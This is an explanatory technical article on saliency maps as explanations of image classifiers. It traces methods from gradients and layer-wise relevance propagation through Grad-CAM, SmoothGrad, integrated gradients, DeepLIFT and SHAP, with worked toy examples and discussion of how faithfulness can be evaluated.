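# Saliency maps as explanation functions: pixel relevance, dependence on the input and agreement with the model's output

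## What a saliency map is and what it is asked to explain

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each feature of an input, meant to show how much each feature mattered to a machine learning model's output. The input is usually an image and the features are its pixels, so people mostly view the map as a heatmap, often laid over the image, with bright spots where the scores are large. Engineers and researchers use these maps to check what an image classifier relies on. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that labels a scan "cancerous". A doctor would want to know whether the lesion or some artifact in the image raised the score for that label.

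The term "saliency map" comes from vision science, where it has a different meaning. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) traces it to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman. In that model, the map records how conspicuous each spot in a scene is, and attention visits the spots in order, starting with the most conspicuous. A red dinner jacket among black tuxedos would score high. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) describes how researchers now score such maps against eye-tracking records, typically from about 15 people per image.

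Vision scientists use saliency maps to predict where people will look, whereas a saliency map used as an explanation is a claim about one particular model. An algorithm that traces the edges in a photograph might have some success at predicting gaze, but it cannot explain a classifier because it doesn't use the classifier to compute the map.

### The model and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a vector of numbers, x. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so x has 150,528 entries. The model is a function that takes x and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Networks for the ImageNet challenge, a standard contest in recognizing objects in photographs, have 1,000 classes and so return 1,000 logits. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

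In the layers before that, a typical unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Weighted sums are linear, and a ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a network built from these parts is piecewise linear. The space of possible images splits into many regions, and within each region the network is a linear function w·x + b, with its own weights w and constant b.

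The gradient of an output is the list of its slopes, one per pixel: how fast the output changes as that pixel changes and the others stay put. Inside a linear region the gradient is simply w. Two pixels and a single unit are enough to see this at work:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.5)

At the input (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the output is 1.5 and the gradient is (2, −1). Brightening the first pixel raises the output, and brightening the second lowers it half as fast. At (0, 2), the sum is −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Small changes to either pixel leave the output at zero, so the gradient there is (0, 0).

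The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies it by analogy with a score that is linear in the pixels, where the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. Close to any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network's nonlinear score, and the weights of that function are the gradient.

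### The explanation function

An explanation function is the rule that produces a saliency map. It takes a model, an input and a chosen output, and returns one score per pixel. It helps to distinguish the rule from the map because a single map can't show whether the rule depends on the model. Checking that requires changing the model and running the rule again.

Papers use different notation for this function. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes it as E(x), which maps an image x to an array of the same shape. This notation leaves out both the classifier, which the paper calls S, and the class, so the reader has to supply them. The paper's formula for the gradient map is ∂S/∂x. But S has one output per class, so taken literally the formula gives a separate gradient for each class. Only the appendix states that the derivative is of one class's logit.

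Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, write σ(f, x), which makes the model an explicit argument. Their f returns a single number, so the class is chosen before σ is applied. (Confusingly, they use the letter S for the map.) Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write Φ(f, x, y; λ), where y is the class and λ is the method's settings. In a method that averages maps over noisy copies of the image, λ would include the amount of noise. The same method can give different maps for different λ.

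The notation matters because the shorter versions allow bad explanations. An edge detector fits E(x) because it takes an image and returns an array of the same shape. Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures look a lot like those of some widely used saliency methods. E(x) also leaves out the model's weights, which the same researchers varied in their experiments.

Leaving out the class causes a similar problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they don't explain why the network preferred the dog to the flute. Rudin objects that papers usually print only the map for the correct class, and a reader who sees only the husky map will probably find it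 convincing.

Explaining a class also requires choosing a number to represent it. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) observes that a model's output is usually not a single number, so someone has to supply a function that reduces it to one. The obvious candidates are the logit and the probability, and they can give different maps. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated images to maximize a class, because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. However, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability.

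A logit's saliency map can change even when the model's probabilities do not. In the two-pixel model, let f be the logit of class A, and let the only other logit always be 0. At (1, 1), the softmax gives A a probability of about 82%. Adding x2 to both logits leaves every probability unchanged at every input, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the gradient of A's logit at (1, 1) changes from (2, −1) to (2, 0), so the second pixel's relevance in the map drops to zero.

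Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this, because anything added to both cancels, but it also changes the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and argues that users often want the comparison, while most methods and evaluations deal only with the single class. Fur texture, for example, might help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

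### Signs, absolute values and color scales

Displaying the scores as an image also involves choices that the viewer doesn't see. If the map is (2, −1) and positive and negative scores have different colors, the viewer can see that the first pixel counts for the output and the second counts against it. If the image shows absolute values instead, the map becomes (2, 1), and the second pixel looks like weaker evidence for the output. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, and for color images they keep only the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

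Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that keeping the signs of the scores helps with handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but that absolute values give clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign in these photographs depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. They also cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far steeper slopes than the rest and can otherwise make the map almost entirely black.

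Rescaling is less visible and arguably matters more. Most software stretches each map to fill the color scale, so (2, −1) and (0.02, −0.01) produce the same picture. Agrawal and colleagues describe this problem for eye-fixation maps, where a nearly flat map and a sharply peaked one can look equally "hot", and the same can happen with explanatory maps. Adebayo and colleagues rescale to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this hides properties such as scores that add up to the output, but argue that it does not affect how people perceive the pictures. That may be right, but it is a weaker defense when a program compares the maps. Hedström and colleagues object that the smallest and largest scores vary almost arbitrarily between methods, which muddles any comparison that scales by them.

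### Two requirements

People want an explanation function to produce a map that depends on the input in the right way and reflects what the model computed.

A rule for making saliency maps can fail by ignoring the input. Suppose a rule returns (2, −1) for f whatever the image is. That is a fair description of the slopes at (1, 1), but at (0, 2) the rule still marks the first pixel as the important one, although no small change to either pixel affects the output. A rule can also fail by copying the input. If it returns the image itself as the map, the map changes with every image and looks like the object in the photograph, but it contains no information about f. Milder versions of this failure are easy to build by accident. Some methods multiply each slope by the pixel's own value, and Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map even if the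 slopes have none.

How much a saliency map should vary with the input depends on what "important" means. Srinivas and Fleuret say that saliency has no single formal definition, and they separate two ideas of importance that people often conflate. The inputs (1, 1) and (3, 1) show the difference. They lie in the same linear region of f, so the gradient is (2, −1) at both, but the output is 1.5 at the first and 5.5 at the second. If a pixel is important when changing it would change the output a lot, the two inputs should get the same map. (Weak dependence, a condition in later impossibility proofs, is a formal version of this.) If a pixel is important when it contributes a lot to the output, the first pixel matters more at (3, 1), where it adds 6 to the sum, than at (1, 1), where it adds 2.

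A saliency map can also fail to reflect how the model computes its output. The functions f and g(x1, x2) = ReLU(−x1 + 2x2 + 0.5) both return 1.5 at (1, 1), but the pixels' roles are swapped. A rule that gives f and g the same map at that point ignores how each function uses the pixels. The randomization tests of 2018 check for this failure in real networks by replacing trained weights with random ones or training on shuffled labels.

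A map can also depend on the model and still fail to account for the size of the output. If the 0.5 in f is changed to 100, the output at (1, 1) rises from 1.5 to 101, but the gradient map stays the same. Multiplying each slope by its pixel value doesn't help much, because the resulting scores, 2 and −1, add up to 1, and the remaining 100 isn't assigned to any pixel. Completeness, the requirement that the output can be recovered from the map, is meant to rule this out.

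### Why nobody can look up the right map

Nobody has the correct map for a trained network, so all of this is hard to check. Smilkov and colleagues noted this in 2017 and Hedström and colleagues in 2024, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still call the verification of these maps an open research question. Vision scientists are better off because they can record more eye movements, but their reference map is still an estimate, and Agrawal and colleagues argue that the usual way of computing it needs replacing.

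A network is hard to explain even when its owner can read every weight. Training produced the weights, so no designer can say what each one is for, and they don't come with a summary that gives one number per pixel. Such a summary may not exist. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which stays recognizable if any one pixel is removed. Each pixel is therefore unimportant by itself, but removing all the pixels of a wheel makes the bicycle much harder to recognize.

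Even complete knowledge of a model does not settle which map is correct. We know everything about f, but its map at (1, 1) is still open to dispute. A map of slopes would be (2, −1), while a map of shares of the 1.5 requires a decision about how to treat the 0.5 that comes from the bias. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods start from different assumptions about what importance means. Such conflicts are common. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

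People can mark where an object is in an image, but their marks don't show which parts of the image the network used. Zhang and colleagues assembled eight image collections with marked regions that they call ground truth. For lung scans, the marks come from the consensus of up to four radiologists, who outline the nodule. If the network relies on a scanner artifact in the corner instead, a correct map would highlight the corner and score badly against the outline. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure a map's agreement with people (alignment) separately from its agreement with the model (faithfulness).

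Without labels, the evidence has to be indirect. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) lists two options, which are to build artificial data for which the right map is known or to use measures that don't need one. Møller and colleagues use such measures, adding or removing pixels in the order the map ranks them and observing how the model's output changes. Adebayo and colleagues instead change the model or its training data in ways that should alter the map, and check whether it does change. If a rule returns the same map for a trained network and for one with scrambled weights, it is no use for debugging the network, whatever the right map is.

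## 1995 to 2016: from gradients to pixel relevance

In the 1990s, researchers used saliency maps to describe a whole trained network rather than its answer for one image. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a small network on 64 PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity. The network had to predict how often the person in the scanner was moving their eyes. Each scan had 34,863 usable voxels (the three-dimensional version of pixels). The researchers defined a voxel's saliency, or importance, as the change in the network's training error after removing that voxel and retraining. Retraining tens of thousands of times was impractical, so they estimated the change from the derivatives of the error instead.

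The most salient voxels lay in the visual cortex, which fits other analyses of the same scans. But there was only one map for all 64 scans, so it couldn't explain the prediction for any particular scan. It also depended on the correct answers, because a voxel was salient only if removing it increased the network's error.

### One explanation per prediction

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) dropped both features. For a classifier that returns the probability p(x) of a class, it explains the prediction at x by the gradient of p at x. This gradient doesn't depend on the true label, so it can explain a wrong prediction as well as a right one.

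In their main test, they trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures cause mutations, and for nine of them the slopes were mostly positive across 4,512 test compounds. In steroids, however, the slopes for one of the nine, epoxide, were almost all just below zero, an exception that a single importance score for the whole model would have hidden. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

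Baehrens and colleagues also noted that gradients can miss important features. If one class forms a cluster with the other class on both sides, the probability peaks in the middle of the cluster. The slope there is zero, so no feature looks important, although moving far enough in either direction would change the prediction. They suggested using second derivatives at such points, which can find the important axis but can't give a sign. Second derivatives also fail where the probability is completely flat.

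Some classifiers return only a label, which has no useful gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smooth classifier to the first one's labels and took the gradient of that. For a classifier of handwritten twos and eights, the substitute disagreed with the original on only 2% of test images. They point out that this procedure gives the same explanation for any two classifiers that agree on all labels. That is reasonable for explaining the labels, but it is a limitation for explaining how a classifier reached them, because the procedure can't distinguish models that use the pixels differently to produce the same labels.

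### Ranking pixels by slope

Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to deep networks for photographs. Their goal was to rank the pixels of an image I₀ by their influence on the score of class c. Their linear approximation of that score, S(I), is a first-order Taylor expansion around I₀:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The map ranks pixels by the size of the entries of w, so the top-ranked pixels need the smallest change to move the score by a given amount. One backward pass through the network gives every entry of w, so the map takes very little computation.

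Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, where entrants draw a box around each object. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background, then used a color segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. With five guesses allowed per image, the error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on labeled boxes and Simonyan's network had not. The result suggests that the slopes tend to be steeper on the object, although the segmentation algorithm also contributed to it, and matching people's boxes shows alignment rather than faithfulness.

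### Sharing out the output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from the output instead of its slope. They asked for a relevance R for each pixel such that

f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_V

where V is the number of pixels. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. They rejected the gradient at x for this purpose because it has no direct relationship to the value f(x).

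A map whose relevances add up to the output can still be misleading. The two-pixel model from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.5), returns 1.5 at (1, 1). Relevances of 1 and 0.5 add up to 1.5, but the positive relevance of the second pixel implies that it supports the output, when it lowers it. Bach and colleagues give a general version of this counterexample and conclude that the rule for dividing the output among the pixels has to follow how the network processed the image.

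Their procedure is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It works backward from the output:

1. Run the image through the network and record the output xᵢ of every neuron.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the score f(x).
3. For a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ, calculate what each neuron i in the layer below supplied to it. This is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias.
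4. Divide Rⱼ in proportion to these amounts, so that neuron i receives (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ. This is the basic rule.
5. Add up what each lower neuron received from all the neurons above it, and repeat until the relevance reaches the pixels.

The procedure is based on a conservation rule that the relevances in every layer should add up to the same total, f(x).

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows how this works:

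h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = 3h1 − h2

At (1, 1), h1 is 1, h2 is 2 and y is 1, so the output starts with a relevance of 1. The hidden neurons contributed 3 and −2 to the output, so these are their relevances. The first hidden neuron received 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, so its relevance of 3 splits into 6 and −3. The second received 1 from each pixel, so its relevance of −2 splits into −1 and −1. Adding each pixel's shares gives x1 a relevance of 5 and x2 a relevance of −4. The relevances in each layer add up to 1.

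Biases break the conservation rule. At (1, 1), the basic rule gives the pixels of f relevances of 2 and −1, which add up to 1 rather than 1.5 because the bias supplies the other 0.5. In general, the inputs of neuron j receive only the fraction 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance. Bach and colleagues allow the missing part to be redistributed over the inputs if necessary. An equal split would give (2.25, −0.75), which adds up to 1.5, but nothing in the model justifies dividing the bias equally between the pixels.

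The basic rule also becomes unstable when large positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 10 and −9.99, the total is 0.01 and the inputs get relevances of 1,000 and −999. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ if zⱼ ≥ 0, and zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) · Rⱼ if zⱼ < 0

Here Rᵢ←ⱼ is the relevance that neuron i receives from neuron j. This rule loses some relevance. With ε = 0.5, the pixels of f get 1.5 and −0.75 at (1, 1), so half of the output is missing from the map. A third rule, alpha-beta, treats the positive and negative amounts separately and gives each group its own weight.

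### Gradient times input

For ReLU networks, the basic rule gives the same map as multiplying each pixel's slope by its value. At the output, the relevance is f(x) and the slope is 1, so the relevance equals the output times the slope. Suppose the same is true of each neuron j in some layer, so that Rⱼ is the neuron's output times the slope of the score with respect to that output. An active ReLU neuron outputs exactly zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ is the slope, and step 4 gives neuron i the amount xᵢwᵢⱼ times the slope at j. Inactive neurons output zero and get no relevance. By the chain rule, adding these amounts over all j gives xᵢ times the slope of the score with respect to xᵢ, so the relation holds in every layer down to the pixels. In the hidden-layer example, the gradient at (1, 1) is (5, −4), the same as the LRP map because both pixels are 1.

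The epsilon and alpha-beta rules, the ones people tend to use in practice, generally give different maps. In 2020, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combined the two to explain classifiers of tissue slides, with the epsilon rule for the final layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers. So a network can have more than one LRP map, and a result for one rule need not hold for another.

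### How would the output change, and what did the pixel contribute?

Srinivas and Fleuret separate two ideas of a pixel's importance: how sensitive the output is to a change in the pixel, and how much the pixel contributes to the output. The gradient corresponds to the first idea and gradient times input to the second. A simpler alternative is to set one pixel at a time to zero and record how far the output falls.

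| Score for f | At (1, 1), where f = 1.5 | At (3, 1), where f = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1), sum 1 | (6, −1), sum 5 |
| Drop when blacked out | (1.5, −1), sum 0.5 | (5.5, −1), sum 4.5 |

The gradient and gradient times input coincide at (1, 1) only because both pixels have the value 1.

At the input (1, 1), blacking out the first pixel takes the sum inside the ReLU from 1.5 to −0.5. The ReLU turns that into zero, so the output falls by 1.5 rather than 2. Blacking out the second pixel raises the output from 1.5 to 2.5, a drop of −1. The gradient and blacking out both describe how the output would change, but they can differ because the gradient describes a tiny change to the input and blacking out is a large one. The two drops add up to 0.5, not to the output of 1.5. A later method called integrated gradients produces scores that do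 add up to the output by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline image.

Gradient times input, which measures contribution, always gives a score of 0 to a pixel whose value is 0. At (1, 0), the second pixel scores 0 even though raising it would lower the output. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball, even when the network recognizes it perfectly. Bach and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on handwritten digits by encoding the two extremes as −1 and 1, so that both ink and empty paper could receive relevance.

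They found that the gap on the left side of a "3" was part of the evidence that it was not an "8". To check this, they flipped pixels by multiplying their values by −1, starting with the most relevant. The score for the correct digit fell quickly, and the network classified many 3s as 8s. Flipping pixels with relevance near zero had little effect. This early perturbation test was stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because it measured the network's response. It also showed that an outline of the digit would have been a poor standard for judging heatmaps, because blank areas mattered too.

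### Occlusion maps

With photographs, researchers usually cover a patch rather than a single pixel. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The occlusion score of a position p is

O(p) = P(x) − P(x with a gray square at p)

where P is that probability. They wanted to know whether the network was recognizing the object or just its surroundings. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

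They showed three such photographs and judged the results by eye. Still, an occlusion map has an advantage over most of the methods below, because each score is a measured change in the output. Its disadvantages are that it requires one run of the network per patch position and that the result depends on the choice of patch. Bach and colleagues pointed out that a gray square may hide a flower well but a gray road badly. The network may also respond differently to a picture with a gray square in it than to a picture with something missing.

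### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus instead wanted mainly to see what pattern in an image excites a particular neuron. Their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, runs the image forward through the network, sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and sends that one back toward the pixels. At each layer it applies the same filters as the network, but flipped. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighborhood, so DeconvNet records the position of each maximum (a "switch") and puts the signal back there.

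Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to improve an existing network. They saw artifacts in its second layer, changed the size and spacing of its first-layer filters, and got better accuracy. This is a good reason to use the pictures, but it doesn't show that they correctly explain any single classification.

Simonyan and colleagues worked out that DeconvNet is nearly the same as computing a gradient. The difference is at the ReLU. Let x be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up and R the signal that arrives on the way back. The gradient passes R down if x was positive, whereas DeconvNet passes R down if R itself is positive:

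- Gradient: R · 1(x > 0)
- DeconvNet: R · 1(R > 0)
- Guided backpropagation: R · 1(x > 0) · 1(R > 0)

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the third rule, guided backpropagation, because DeconvNet failed to produce recognizable pictures for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. Guided backpropagation removes every signal that would lower the activation of the neuron under study.

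The hidden-layer network shows what each rule does. The signals arriving at h1 and h2 are 3 and −1. Both ReLUs are on at (1, 1), but the first is off at (1, 3) because 2 − 3 is negative.

| Rule | Map at (1, 1) | Map at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, −4) | (−1, −1) |
| DeconvNet | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (6, −3) | (0, 0) |

DeconvNet's map is the same at both inputs. If the signal always starts at 1, the map is the same at every input, because without pooling there are no switches and nothing else in the backward pass depends on the image. Springenberg and colleagues knew this and used it to picture what the lower layers had learned in general, but as an explanation of one prediction, the map fails the requirement that it depend on the input. Guided backpropagation's map does depend on the input, but it isn't a gradient either. At (1, 3), the map is blank even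 though brightening either pixel would lower the output.

Springenberg and colleagues argued for guided backpropagation by visually comparing its images with those from the other two rules. They reported a striking difference in quality, with sharper and cleaner shapes. They did not measure whether the sharper images explained the network better, and later tests gave reasons to doubt that they did.

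### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) criticized guided backpropagation for giving nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both, and they wanted maps that differed between classes. Their method uses the last convolutional layer, which combines edges and textures into larger parts but still retains their locations. The layer's output is a stack of feature maps A¹, A², …, each a small grid (14 by 14 in the networks they used) showing where one kind of pattern occurs.

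Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight for class c, which is the average slope of the class's logit y^c over the Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y^c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the small grid to the size of the image. Because it averages the slopes, they determine only how much each feature map counts, and all the information about location comes from the feature maps. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), produced similar maps but required a network with a particular final structure. Grad-CAM removed that restriction.

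The map L is blurry, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map G, pixel by pixel. The result, L × G, is Guided Grad-CAM. It has the fine detail of G, restricted to the region that L marks for the class.

In one study, 43 online workers saw a visualization of one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it was. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, which is worse than guessing. The sharpest maps therefore did not help people tell the classes apart. But 61% is not very high either, and the study measured only whether people could identify the class. A map could help them do that without reflecting how the network reached its score.

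To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They took this as evidence that their maps were the most faithful. Their maps did score highest, but the correlations are all low, and they are hard to interpret because occlusion defines relevance in its own way.

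Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, which it is if the map is used to locate the dog. But the map explains little about why the network no longer classified the image as a dog.

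Grad-CAM helped find a real fault in a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. The network relied on faces and hairstyles, and 93% of the nurses in its training images were women. Adding male nurses and female doctors to those images raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%. The success of a repair based on the maps is better evidence for Grad-CAM than any of the maps alone.

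### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the grain comes from slopes that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved a photograph slightly in a random direction, so little that a person couldn't see the difference and the network's answer stayed correct, and the slopes for a single pixel changed substantially along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps M of n noisy copies of the image:

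M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

At (0.25, 1), the sum inside the ReLU in f is zero. The gradient is (2, −1) just to one side of this point and (0, 0) just to the other. Half of the noisy copies land on each side, so with enough copies the SmoothGrad map approaches (1, −0.5). This average is a fair summary of the neighborhood, although f doesn't have that gradient anywhere.

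The user has to choose σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They said they chose these settings by eye. On 200 random images, they judged SmoothGrad more coherent than the plain gradient, meaning that the bright pixels stayed on the object. But they acknowledged that the grain might accurately describe the network, and a coherent map would be wrong for a network that does use scattered background pixels.

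Researchers normally judged visualizations by eye at the time. According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a major limitation of visualization research was that interpretation typically depended on inspection by the method's inventors.

### Later use

Several of these methods have stayed in use. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains its network with a variant of guided backpropagation, years after researchers had published strong objections to that method. Researchers were still correcting SmoothGrad when *AdaptGrad* (2024) pointed out that the method's added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, which adds noise to the map. In 2026, researchers published new work on evaluating and refining class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM.

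## 2015 to 2019: requiring the scores to account for the output

A gradient map can miss a feature that produced the entire output. Take a model with a single input:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient map gives the model's only input a relevance of 0. This problem is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly doesn't change the output.

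Blacking out features one at a time can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1, and setting either input to 0 leaves it at 1 because the other input is enough by itself. Both inputs therefore score 0, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

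### Axioms for a map

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, responded by writing down requirements, or axioms, that a method should satisfy for every model. They chose this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad map from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the image. Their axioms compare the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs they use a black image. For a model F, the main axioms are:

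- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in one feature and F gives them different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same maps, however they compute their outputs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The gradient fails sensitivity in the saturated model, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation fail it too. They treat completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature has to account for the whole difference in output. Completeness resembles the conservation rule of LRP, except that it subtracts the output at the baseline.

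The argument for implementation invariance is that training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights it produced. That is reasonable if the map is supposed to explain the function. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the axiom makes a method ignore every aspect of the implementation, so the map can't reveal anything about how the network computes the function.

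### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues then constructed a method that satisfies all of these axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so that after a fraction α of the way the image is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

where the slopes are those at the current point. Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output:

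F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integrated gradients score of pixel i is the i-th term of this sum, which is the pixel's difference from its baseline value multiplied by the average slope of F with respect to that pixel along the line. Since the sum equals F(x) − F(x′), the scores add up to that amount.

In the saturated model, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals s(2) − s(0). In the two-input version, each input gets a score of 0.5.

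For a real network, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total and using more points if they don't. This check catches errors in the approximation, but it can't show that the total is divided correctly among the pixels.

The method did help them find a fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbors, which the network was supposed to take into account. They looked into the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms. This is better evidence for the method than a plausible picture, because they could confirm the fault without the map.

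Paths other than a straight line give different scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values, but they acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also satisfy their axioms.

### DeepLIFT and SHAP

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, reaches the same total with a single backward pass. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, which they call a reference. During the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated model, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, whereas the slope was 0, so x gets a score of 1.

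This shortcut violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of two networks that compute the same function:

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), A and B both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, while DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP, but it can't apply to LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, where the map equals gradient times input.

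SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the features from "absent" to "present" one at a time, credits each feature with the resulting change in the output, and averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. The changes add up to the same total in every order, so the averaged credits also add up to that total.

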